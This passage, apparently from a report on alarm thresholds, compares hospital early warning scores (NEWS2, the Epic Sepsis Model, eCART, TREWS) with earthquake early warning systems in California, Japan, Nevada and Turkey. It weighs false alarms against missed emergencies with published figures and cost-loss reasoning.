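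NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients with a type of respiratory failure in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* found that mistakenly using this scale for other patients could double the staff's workload while identifying only slightly more of the patients who later die.

### A trigger of 5 or 7

In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) worked out how the two triggers would affect a large hospital in Birmingham, England. They analysed 100,362 admissions from 2018 and 2019, when staff recorded NEWS2 but still responded to an older score. They counted a death or an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours as an event. They left out patients with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, who accounted for 88 percent of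 deaths outside intensive care. Among the remaining patients, an event followed only 0.22 percent of the first scores of the day.

| | Trigger at 5 | Trigger at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Assessments per event found | 52 | 25 |
| Patients flagged per 100 each day | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Alerts per 100 patients each day, with repeats | 37.6 | 12.9 |
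| Full-time clinicians needed per 100 patients | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The first four rows use each patient's first score of the day, and the others use every score. The staffing figures are based on the assumption that each flagged patient gets a single one-hour response a day. If staff responded to every alert, a trigger of 5 would require 7.8 clinicians per 100 patients, because the average flagged patient sets off three alerts a day.

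Pankhurst and colleagues report counts for each trigger score. Subtracting the counts at each trigger from those at the trigger one point lower gives the risk at each exact score. That risk shows how many false alarms lowering the trigger by a point would add for each extra emergency caught.

| First score of the day | Times recorded | Events within 24 hours | Probability | False alarms per event |
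|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,691 | 50 | 0.4% | 253 |
| 5 | 6,541 | 52 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 6 | 3,428 | 63 | 1.8% | 53 |
| 7 | 1,729 | 48 | 2.8% | 35 |

A hospital that responds at a score of 5 instead of 6 makes 125 needless assessments for each additional event it finds, although the average across all its alarms is only 51 per event. If it would accept no more than 60 for each additional event, it should respond at 6.

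In the same counts, adding the rule about single signs to a trigger of 5 brings 8,040 more assessments and finds 20 more events, or about 400 false alarms for each extra event. Lowering the trigger to 4 would find more events, with fewer false alarms for each. The rule did much better in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, where adding it to a score designed for frail older patients produced about 13 false alarms per extra event. That study covered an acute geriatric ward and counted several types of clinical event, so a much larger share of its alarms could be correct.

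### The Epic Sepsis Model

Machine-learned scores use more information than a nurse can add up by hand. One of the most widely used in the United States predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and found 843 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33 percent and its positive predictive value was 12 percent. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged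 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said the low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. But a higher threshold would have found fewer than a third of the cases. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

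Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of a single regression equation, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Its training also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, based on signs of infection and organ failure. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

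Tests of version 2 have been more favourable. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi reported an area under the curve of 0.90 in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found that version 2 was better at every site. To compare sites, the researchers used the threshold that found 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

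| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold score | Specificity | Positive predictive value per patient | Alerts per case within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 60 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 43 |

These figures leave out some of the fastest cases. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. They made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model would have given no useful warning for these patients, it would have found about 42 percent of Michigan's cases rather than 60 percent.

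### Counting patients, alerts and late alarms

The last two columns of the table count different things for the same model at the same threshold. In Michigan, the positive predictive value of 13 percent per patient means that about 8 patients were flagged for each one who developed sepsis during the stay. A nurse who treated each alert as a warning about the next four hours would answer 69 alerts for each case of sepsis.

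*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient and per-prediction results for a sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, using a version that had not been trained on local records. The area under the curve was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. There were 6 false alerts for each correct one when counted per patient, and 24 when counted per prediction.

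Counting by patient makes the model look better than it is, because Tuttle and colleagues scored the two groups differently. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. If a patient set off ten false alarms and then developed sepsis on the fifth day, none of the ten would count against the model. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

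The researchers also calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged it, which may explain part of the fall to 0.62. This method gave the model no credit for recognising that the first hours are the most dangerous. Wong and colleagues pooled the hours and found 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction.

A similar effect appears with NEWS2. In Birmingham, the area under the curve was 0.78 for the first score of the day but 0.85 for all scores. Nurses recorded an average of nine scores in the 24 hours before an event, twice the usual number, so counting every score gives extra weight to patients staff were already watching closely.

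The owner should count patients if a flag puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, and pages if each flag sends a page. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden, but this can also block an important alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the area under the curve fell to 0.53 because early false alarms blocked later warnings.

A correct alarm can also come too late. Version 1 of the Epic model included antibiotics among its inputs, so its score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 2024 study in which version 1's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began, when a warning would have been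 most useful.

Version 2 was less affected when Wong and colleagues stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). Its area under the curve fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. Stopping at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but stopping at the first lactate test reduced the area under the curve from 0.89 to 0.75. To measure what a detector adds, its owner should therefore count only the alarms that come before the earliest sign that staff were already concerned.

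### Moving a threshold to another hospital

The threshold needed to find 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems compared. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more cases than Emory did. Each system had trained the model on its own patients, so the same score could mean different things in different systems. Wong and colleagues also suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in specialist hospitals, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. Differences in the sepsis rate don't explain the gap, because Michigan had slightly more sepsis than Emory but needed a much lower threshold.

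The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is at the hospital. If MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity applied at Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of the flagged patients would have sepsis, compared with 20 percent at MetroHealth. Oregon's actual figure was only 26 percent because the model was less specific there. A hospital that adjusted only for its sepsis rate would have expected far too few false alarms.

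The safest way to move a threshold to a new unit is to keep the probability at which staff act and find the local score that corresponds to it. If a hospital decides to respond when the risk of an event within 24 hours reaches 1.5 percent, the threshold on Birmingham's wards is a NEWS2 score of 6. If events were three times as common in an admissions unit and the score separated patients equally well, a score of 4 would mean a risk of about 1.2 percent and a score of 5 about 2.3 percent, so the unit should respond at 5.

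Giving every site the same sensitivity does not achieve this. Neither does using the Youden index, because the number of false alarms that count as much as one more case found changes with the base rate. In the Massachusetts data, the index gave a threshold of 9 for all encounters, which flagged 21 percent of them, and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Sepsis rates in the two groups were 2.9 and 10 percent, so finding one more case counted as much as avoiding about 33 false alarms in the first group and 9 in the second.

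Hospitals also need to define the emergency the same way when they compare results. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients. The share with sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 percent, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Prediction accuracy and deaths

A more accurate score saves lives only if staff respond to it effectively. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 encounters. The most accurate was eCART, a machine-learning score that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other records. The original NEWS, which nurses can calculate by hand, was more accurate than two other AI scores, including the Epic Deterioration Index. At the high-risk thresholds, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index.

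Yet the Epic index may have helped patients in New Jersey. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, describes 11 hospitals that used it to alert rapid response teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall. Still, whether a team has time to respond may matter more than how accurate the score is. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* tested the predictions of the newest version of eCART at 21 hospitals, on almost 1.8 million past admissions and then on new patients, but did not test whether using it reduced deaths.

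Randomised trials have had mixed results. The most encouraging tested CONCERN, which estimates risk from nurses' records, across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the system and 0.95 percent in units without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. CONCERN complicates the rule about late alarms because it detects when nurses are watching a patient more closely. The bedside nurse may already be worried by the time the alert appears, but a doctor who isn't can learn of the risk from it.

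Other randomised trials found no benefit. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 trial of 19,116 patients in which alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to a nurse manager changed neither outcome. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) displayed patients' changing risk on screens and trained staff to use the displays, but outcomes did not improve. However, staff moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients into those beds, which weakened the comparison.

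Trials of sepsis alerts have more often measured the speed of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a trial of 598 emergency patients in which an alert to doctors and a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai trial, an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. Faster treatment should help some patients, but a shorter time to antibiotics does not show that an alert prevented deaths.

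No randomised trial has tested how the best-known sepsis system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), affects deaths. Scientific American reports that staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used it in more than 760,000 encounters, and that the results suggest earlier diagnosis and lower mortality. The analysis of deaths covered 6,877 patients whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alerts staff confirmed promptly with the rest. Staff may confirm an alert sooner when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival.

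*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has the same weakness. Among flagged patients, cardiac arrests were about half as common in those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours as in the rest, but staff chose whom to reassess, so the faster response may not explain the difference.

The most relevant study design for setting a threshold compares patients just above it with patients just below it. These patients should be almost equally ill, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, with 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients who had a rapid response call,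 a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This estimates the benefit to borderline patients, which is needed to weigh false alarms against missed emergencies. However, the combined figure counts a rapid response call the same as a cardiac arrest, which is much more serious.

### The case for low triggers and the case for high ones

Clinicians who favour low triggers worry about the time lost when nobody notices a patient getting worse. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that vital signs often worsen about 24 hours before a death or a transfer to intensive care. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. In Birmingham, a trigger of 7 applied to the first score of the day would have missed 74 percent of events. A score of 5 starts hourly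 checks, so a low trigger gives nurses more chances to notice later deterioration.

Those who favour higher triggers point out that even a trigger of 5 missed more than half of the events. The same staff who respond to alarms have to find the rest through ward rounds and reports of symptoms. Pankhurst and colleagues concluded that alarms at 5 could take enough time from this work to harm care overall, and did not support using that trigger for every inpatient at their hospital. They also found little evidence that responding to such scores improves survival. The earlier studies of alarms suggest that repeated alerts can also make staff slower to respond. With paper charts, staff could use their judgement about which scores to escalate, but electronic records send every alert automatically.

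The disagreement depends mainly on how often an assessment changes what happens to the patient. Suppose an assessment prevents serious harm in one of every ten events found. If each assessment takes an hour, assessing patients with a score of exactly 5 would take about 1,260 hours per patient helped, compared with about 360 hours at a score of 7. If a ward doctor could make the first check in 15 minutes, the time at a score of 5 would fall to about 315 hours. The one-hour estimate comes from a Dutch team with critical care skills, so it probably overstates the work needed at the lower trigger.

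In the short term, staffing may determine the threshold. Suppose a hospital has 500 inpatients and always has one clinician on duty to answer alarms, allowing at most 24 one-hour assessments a day. At Birmingham's rates, with one response per patient a day, a trigger of 7 would require about 21 assessments a day, a trigger of 6 about 36 and a trigger of 5 about 62. The hospital can manage only the trigger of 7, which leaves little spare capacity for a busy night. If it judges that the harms justify a trigger of 6, using 7 instead will leave about 15 patients a day without an assessment they should have had.

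Better scores can reduce that gap. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* found that a machine-learned score for intensive care could match the sensitivity of a NEWS2 trigger of 7 with about one-seventeenth as many alarms. The gain may be smaller on general wards, where fewer patients have abnormal vital signs.

Hospitals can also have someone away from the ward check alerts first. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a system at Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare provider, in which specially trained nurses review flagged patients' records remotely before contacting the hospital's rapid response team. Flagged patients had lower 30-day mortality at hospitals with the system than at hospitals still waiting for it. Kaiser's threshold produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, which would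 be about 14 a day in the 500-patient hospital.

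## Earthquake alerts: setting a threshold when there is no time for review

An earthquake system has to send its alert before anyone can look at the data, whereas a hospital can send a nurse to check an alarm. ShakeAlert, the US West Coast system, has staff on watch around the clock, but they check an alert only after it has gone out, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. A useful warning therefore depends on the software's estimate and on a threshold the system's owner chose in advance.

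### From the first waves to an alert

A sensor triggers when it records movement that resembles an earthquake's fast first waves. ShakeAlert needs triggers from at least four sensors, placed about 20 kilometres apart. The software uses the timing and strength of the signals to estimate where the earthquake started and how large it is. It then predicts the shaking at each distance with an equation fitted to past earthquakes. The alert area covers the places where predicted shaking reaches the threshold, and phones inside it receive the alert. The software repeats the calculation as more data arrive.

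ShakeAlert (2024) reports that its first message about a magnitude-5.7 earthquake 39 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. The message had the right magnitude and a location about 3 miles off. By then the destructive waves, which travel at about 2.5 miles per second, had probably reached Carson City.

Faster alerts rely on less data and can be badly wrong. Five seconds after a magnitude-4.7 earthquake began in Sichuan on August 24, 2026, the Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, China, issued a warning that put the magnitude at 7.7. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the institute's estimate fell to 6.4 one second later and to 3.7 a second after that. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the error. But a shallow earthquake's destructive waves travel another five miles in that time, which roughly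 doubles the area they cross before anyone is warned.

### The public thresholds in California and Japan

Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake, and intensity measures how strongly it shakes a particular place. The United States uses the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, on which III is weak shaking, IV is light and VII is strong enough to cause moderate damage. Engineers also measure shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Intensity IV is roughly 2 percent g and VII is roughly 20 percent g.

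The two US thresholds in the table come from the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* website, and the Japanese one comes from Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

| Public alert | When people receive it |
|---|---|
| MyShake, a phone app | Magnitude 4.5 or more, and predicted intensity of at least III where they are |
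| Wireless Emergency Alerts, which US authorities send to phones in a chosen area | Magnitude 5.0 or more, and predicted intensity of at least IV where they are |
| Japan's earthquake early warning | Predicted shaking of at least "lower 5" on Japan's own intensity scale |

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) equates level 4 on the Japanese scale, the level below "lower 5", with about VI or VII on the US scale. Japan therefore issues alerts only when it predicts much stronger shaking than California requires, although it warns a whole district if any part of it passes the threshold.

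California's low thresholds produce many precautionary alerts. In June 2026, a magnitude-5.6 earthquake caused damage and injuries in Mendocino County. Phones as far away as Oakland, Berkeley and Concord received alerts, as the system's owners intended, even though people there felt little or nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes the distant alerts to the "weak" minimum for delivery.

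### What a perfect system would miss

Minson and colleagues showed that sending an alert only when the predicted shaking reaches the level that does damage would miss most damaging shaking, even if the system had each earthquake's final magnitude and full extent the moment it began. The only remaining uncertainty would be in the shaking, which typically varies by a factor of two around the prediction because of differences in the earthquake, the rock the waves pass through and the ground at the site. If the prediction is 10 percent g, the actual shaking will be between 5 and 20 percent g about two-thirds of the time.

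There are too few recordings of strong shaking to test such a system directly, so the researchers simulated earthquakes between magnitude 4 and 8. One catalogue covers 480,000 years in California and contains about 40 million ruptures, for which they calculated the shaking in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. Another contains 10 million earthquakes at random locations. For each earthquake, they compared the predicted shaking with a simulated actual value drawn at random from the range around the prediction. The proportions of correct and missed alerts were similar in all four cities and in the random catalogue, which suggests that these proportions don't depend much on local faults.

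With both the damage level and the alert threshold at 20 percent g, 63 percent of the outcomes in the random catalogue were missed alerts, 25 percent were correct alerts, and 12 percent were alerts for shaking that stayed below 20 percent g. These shares exclude the vast number of earthquakes that neither caused damaging shaking nor set off an alert. The perfect system therefore warned of only 28 percent of the damaging shaking. At 2 percent g, missed and correct alerts were about equally common.

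Misses dominate because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. Each one-unit drop in magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes but only halves the shaking at a given distance. If damage starts at 20 percent g, an earthquake with predicted shaking of 40 percent g has an 84 percent chance of doing damage and sets off an alert. For each such earthquake, there are about 100 at the same distance that are two magnitudes smaller, with predicted shaking of 10 percent g. Each of these has a 16 percent chance of doing damage but sets off no alert, so together they produce about 16 missed emergencies. The imbalance in the full catalogue is smaller, partly because it includes earthquakes at many distances.

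### How far below the damage level to alert

Minson and colleagues propose sending alerts for predicted shaking well below the level that causes damage. They call an alert false if the actual shaking stays below the damage level, but every false alert in their simulation is precautionary, because it concerns a real earthquake.

To compare thresholds, they calculate how much of the preventable loss a user avoids. With C as the cost of acting and L as the loss that action prevents, as in the cost–loss rule, their formula is equivalent to:

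share of loss avoided = share of damaging events caught × [1 − (C ÷ L) ÷ share of alerts that are correct]

The table applies it to the random catalogue for a user who suffers damage at 20 percent g. The researchers report most of the catch and precautionary rates, and the remaining figures follow from the formula.

| Chance of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Predicted shaking at that chance | Damaging events caught | Alerts that are precautionary | Loss avoided if C is 1% of L | Loss avoided if C is 20% of L |
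|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.2% g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 6.4% g | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

Someone who can take cover with almost no disruption does far better with the lowest threshold, although about four in five alerts are precautionary. The last column applies to the paper's hypothetical printer, who can stop the presses for $200 to avoid a $1,000 jam. If the printer is alerted at a 5 percent chance, unnecessary stops cost nearly as much as the alerts save. The cost–loss rule puts the printer's best threshold at 20 percent, which corresponds to predicted shaking of about 11 percent g. Even an error-free system could save the printer only 80 percent of the loss, because each justified stop still costs $200.

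Minson and colleagues expect that even users who tolerate few false alerts should set their threshold well below the damage level, since misses are otherwise the most common outcome. Their cost model supports this only if acting costs less than half what it saves. If stopping the presses cost $700, the printer should wait for a 70 percent chance of damage, or predicted shaking of about 29 percent g, even though most damaging earthquakes would then come without a warning. Users with costs this high gain little from early warning at any threshold, and the researchers doubt that early warning suits nuclear plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

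A low threshold also gives people more warning time. In the first few seconds, a large earthquake looks the same as a small one, so a system that alerts only when it predicts damaging shaking has to wait for the earthquake to grow. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) gives the example of a magnitude-8 earthquake spreading from the northern San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. The city would get at most 8 seconds of warning before strong shaking with a threshold of 20 percent g, but could get 48 seconds with a threshold of 2 percent g, because the alert would go out when the earthquake had reached only magnitude 7.

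This helps explain why California's public thresholds are so low. At the edge of the Wireless Emergency Alert area, the predicted shaking is about 2 percent g. If the magnitude estimate were final, the chance of shaking above 20 percent g there would be only about 1 in 2,200 under Minson and colleagues' assumptions. Protection from damage would hardly justify an alert at those odds. But an earthquake may still be growing when the alert goes out, and some people want a warning of frightening shaking even if it does no damage.

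Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, looked for the best alert thresholds using shaking maps of 143 real earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. They considered users who want warnings for target shaking intensities from 4 to 6. When the alert threshold equalled the target, the alert area was too small even if the system estimated the earthquake accurately. Lowering the threshold enlarged the area, which reduced missed alerts but added precautionary ones.

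Saunders and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the most correct alerts while confining most precautionary alerts to places where people would probably still feel some shaking. They did not put a value on the harm from each type of error. The chosen thresholds also gave the longest warning times. The limit on precautionary alerts is sensible for a public system, because the harm from each type of error varies widely among users, and people who feel a tremor can at least see why their phone sounded. It still involves a judgement about harm, since it treats alerting someone who feels a slight tremor as acceptable and alerting someone who feels nothing as something to avoid.

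Neither study settles how the public will respond to years of precautionary alerts. Minson and colleagues suggest that the alerts might serve as drills, but their cost model assumes that people keep taking cover. If people respond less after needless alerts, as they did in some of the tornado and air-raid studies, the best threshold for phone alerts will be higher than the model implies.

### Different thresholds for trains, lifts and phones

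An automatic action can have its own threshold, based on the losses at one site. *Expected loss-based alarm threshold set for earthquake early warning systems* (Iervolino, Giorgio and Manfredi, 2007) uses the example of a classroom where pupils shelter under their desks when the alarm sounds. A needless alarm interrupts the lesson, and a missed one leaves pupils exposed to structural damage and falling objects. For each possible reading from the seismic network, the researchers calculate the expected loss with and without an alarm, and they set the threshold where the two are equal. The calculation can include a small chance of injury in moderate shaking and a larger chance in strong shaking, so it doesn't have to assume that damage begins at one exact level of shaking.

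In *Earthquake Probability-Based Automated Decision-Making Framework for Earthquake Early Warning* (2013), Wu, Beck and Heaton, engineers at the California Institute of Technology, added time to the factors that determine whether to act. They consider whether an action can finish before the shaking arrives, and whether waiting for more data is worth the lost warning time. An action that takes ten seconds has little value when shaking is four seconds away, however likely the damage is.

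Trains, lifts and phones need different thresholds because they differ in both cost and time:

- **A phone alert** asks someone to drop to the floor and take cover, which costs a few seconds. If that is 1 percent of the harm it prevents, the threshold is a 1 percent chance of damage. With damage at 20 percent g, this corresponds to predicted shaking of about 4 percent g. The person also has to notice the alert, understand it and move, so several seconds of the warning are lost.
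- **A train** benefits from every second of braking. Suppose it is travelling at 70 miles per hour and can lose 2 miles per hour each second. With the 8 seconds of warning from the San Andreas example, it would still be doing 54 when the shaking arrived, but with 48 seconds it could stop completely. A false alarm delays all the passengers on the line, so an operator might slow trains at a low probability and stop them only at a higher one.
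- **A lift** can stop at the next floor and open its doors. A false alarm costs the passengers perhaps a minute, while a missed emergency can trap them for hours when rescuers are busiest. The threshold should therefore be very low, provided that the lift restarts by itself. If a technician has to reset every lift after an alarm, the cost rises sharply and so should the threshold.

The lift also shows how the predicted shaking at which a system should act depends on the uncertainty of the prediction, even when the harms stay the same. Suppose the lift's owner decides to act at a 5 percent chance of damaging shaking. With the usual uncertainty, that means acting when predicted shaking reaches 6.4 percent g. Shaking inside a building is harder to predict than shaking at the ground, and if the uncertainty were 50 percent larger, the lift would have to act at 3.6 percent g to keep the same 5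 percent threshold. Minson and colleagues describe newer methods that use shaking already recorded in the same earthquake and could cut the usual uncertainty by about 20 percent. The lift could then wait for a prediction of 8 percent g.

### The false alert in Nevada

Just after 8:07 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City. The system predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds later, light shaking in Reno and South Lake Tahoe, and weak shaking in Sacramento (ShakeAlert, 2025). Because the reported magnitude was above 5.0, Wireless Emergency Alerts went to the area with predicted shaking of intensity IV or more. Other alerts reached the San Francisco Bay Area. Staff then checked the data, found that no earthquake had occurred, and removed the report from the USGS website.

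Of the five stations behind the alert, three shared faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, one had a broken seismometer, and one had picked up local noise, which USGS describes as common but rarely strong enough to matter. If the software had counted the three stations with the shared fault as one source, it would have had only three sources, below the minimum of four for an alert. Raising the minimum to five would have made no difference, since five stations had triggered. A minimum of six would have stopped this alert but would also delay real ones. Where stations are 20 kilometres apart, the fast waves take about three seconds to cross each gap, while the destructive waves travel about 13 kilometres.

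Raising the alert threshold would also have been a poor remedy. A minimum magnitude of 6.0 would have blocked the false alert, but it would also have blocked the alerts for the real magnitude-5.7 earthquake in the same part of Nevada a year earlier and for the damaging Mendocino earthquake in 2026. The thresholds worked as intended, but the estimate was completely wrong, so the checks that come before the estimate are what need to be fixed.

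Six days after the alert, five members of Congress from California wrote to the director of USGS (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking when there was none, and what safeguards existed to validate unusual readings. They also asked how USGS was working with emergency officials to assess the effects, and what criteria determine whether the public gets an alert.

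In January 2026, USGS gave a detailed answer to the first question. On the second, it said that its software's safeguards against this kind of false signal had proved insufficient, but it did not explain which checks had failed. It was still working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, and said these must not slow the alerts. Its statement did not mention any work with emergency officials. By September 2026, Nevada was planning a statewide ShakeAlert network, according to 2 News Nevada's *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state*. More stations could help the software reject a false signal, because a real earthquake should also trigger nearby sensors, but only if the stations don't all depend on the same communications link.

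Japan had a comparable failure on October 16, 2026, when its system estimated a magnitude of 9.9 and warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan. Xinhua reports that the actual earthquake had a magnitude of 6.9 and occurred at Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The system had predicted shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese scale, but the strongest recorded in Japan was 1. The warning had already disrupted train services when the agency cancelled it after eight minutes.

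News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes two causes of the false alert. A programming defect let the software use one location to calculate the magnitude and another to predict the shaking. A human error during an update had also disabled a check meant to exclude distant stations from the magnitude calculation. The agency had introduced that check in 2020 to prevent a repeat of an earlier error (春夏冬, 2026, *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪*). The agency had repaired both faults by November 17. A system's owner should test its safeguards after every update by feeding it old false signals, since a disabled check may otherwise go unnoticed until the next false alert.

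If system owners classify alerts only by whether an earthquake occurred, they will count the Japanese warning triggered by the Kamchatka earthquake as precautionary, along with the Bay Area alerts for the Mendocino earthquake. But the Japanese warning was caused by a faulty estimate rather than a deliberately low threshold like the one used in the Bay Area. Owners need to record these causes separately, or they may respond to a software fault by raising a threshold that was right.

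### Android's under-sent alert in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts can work without a national seismic network. Stationary phones detect shaking with their motion sensors and report it to a server, which looks for many reports from the same area and estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Boone and Rodriguez (2026) note in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* that the service can warn people in countries such as Venezuela that have no system of their own. In California, Android phones instead use the same technology as the MyShake app.

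Android has two levels of alert. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for weak or light shaking. "Take Action," for stronger shaking, takes over the screen and makes a loud sound even if the phone is on silent. The difference mattered on February 6, 2023, when a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 a.m., while most people were asleep.

Google's system detected the earthquake in Turkey but estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. The BBC reported in *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* (2025) that the company sent just 469 "Take Action" alerts, and about half a million "Be Aware" alerts that a sleeping person could easily miss. Anyone who counted every alert sent as a success would have overlooked that the system missed the emergency for almost everyone in serious danger.

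A lower threshold could not have solved this. Minson and colleagues use a relationship between magnitude and shaking in which underestimating an earthquake by about three magnitude units makes the predicted shaking seven to ten times too weak at a given distance. To compensate, Google would have had to cut its threshold by the same factor, which would have woken people for small earthquakes everywhere.

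Google's researchers instead changed the estimate by revising the detection algorithm, then replayed the data from the earthquake (Allen, Barski and colleagues, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, 2025). The revised version would have sent 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. This is encouraging, but the researchers revised the algorithm knowing what had gone wrong in this earthquake, so its performance in later large earthquakes is a better test.

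Smaller errors of the same kind are easier to tolerate. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the 2023 Turkish earthquakes through EPIC, a ShakeAlert algorithm that uses data from seismic stations. EPIC could have issued its first alert for the magnitude-7.8 earthquake within 4 seconds, with an early estimate of about magnitude 7. It tends to underestimate large earthquakes because it uses only the first 4 seconds of the fast waves. That error lowers the predicted shaking by a factor of about 1.7, which is within the normal variation between earthquakes. With alert thresholds of intensity 3 or 4, places that later had shaking of intensity 6 to 8 could still have received up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning.

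## Conversations: detecting suicide risk and planned violence

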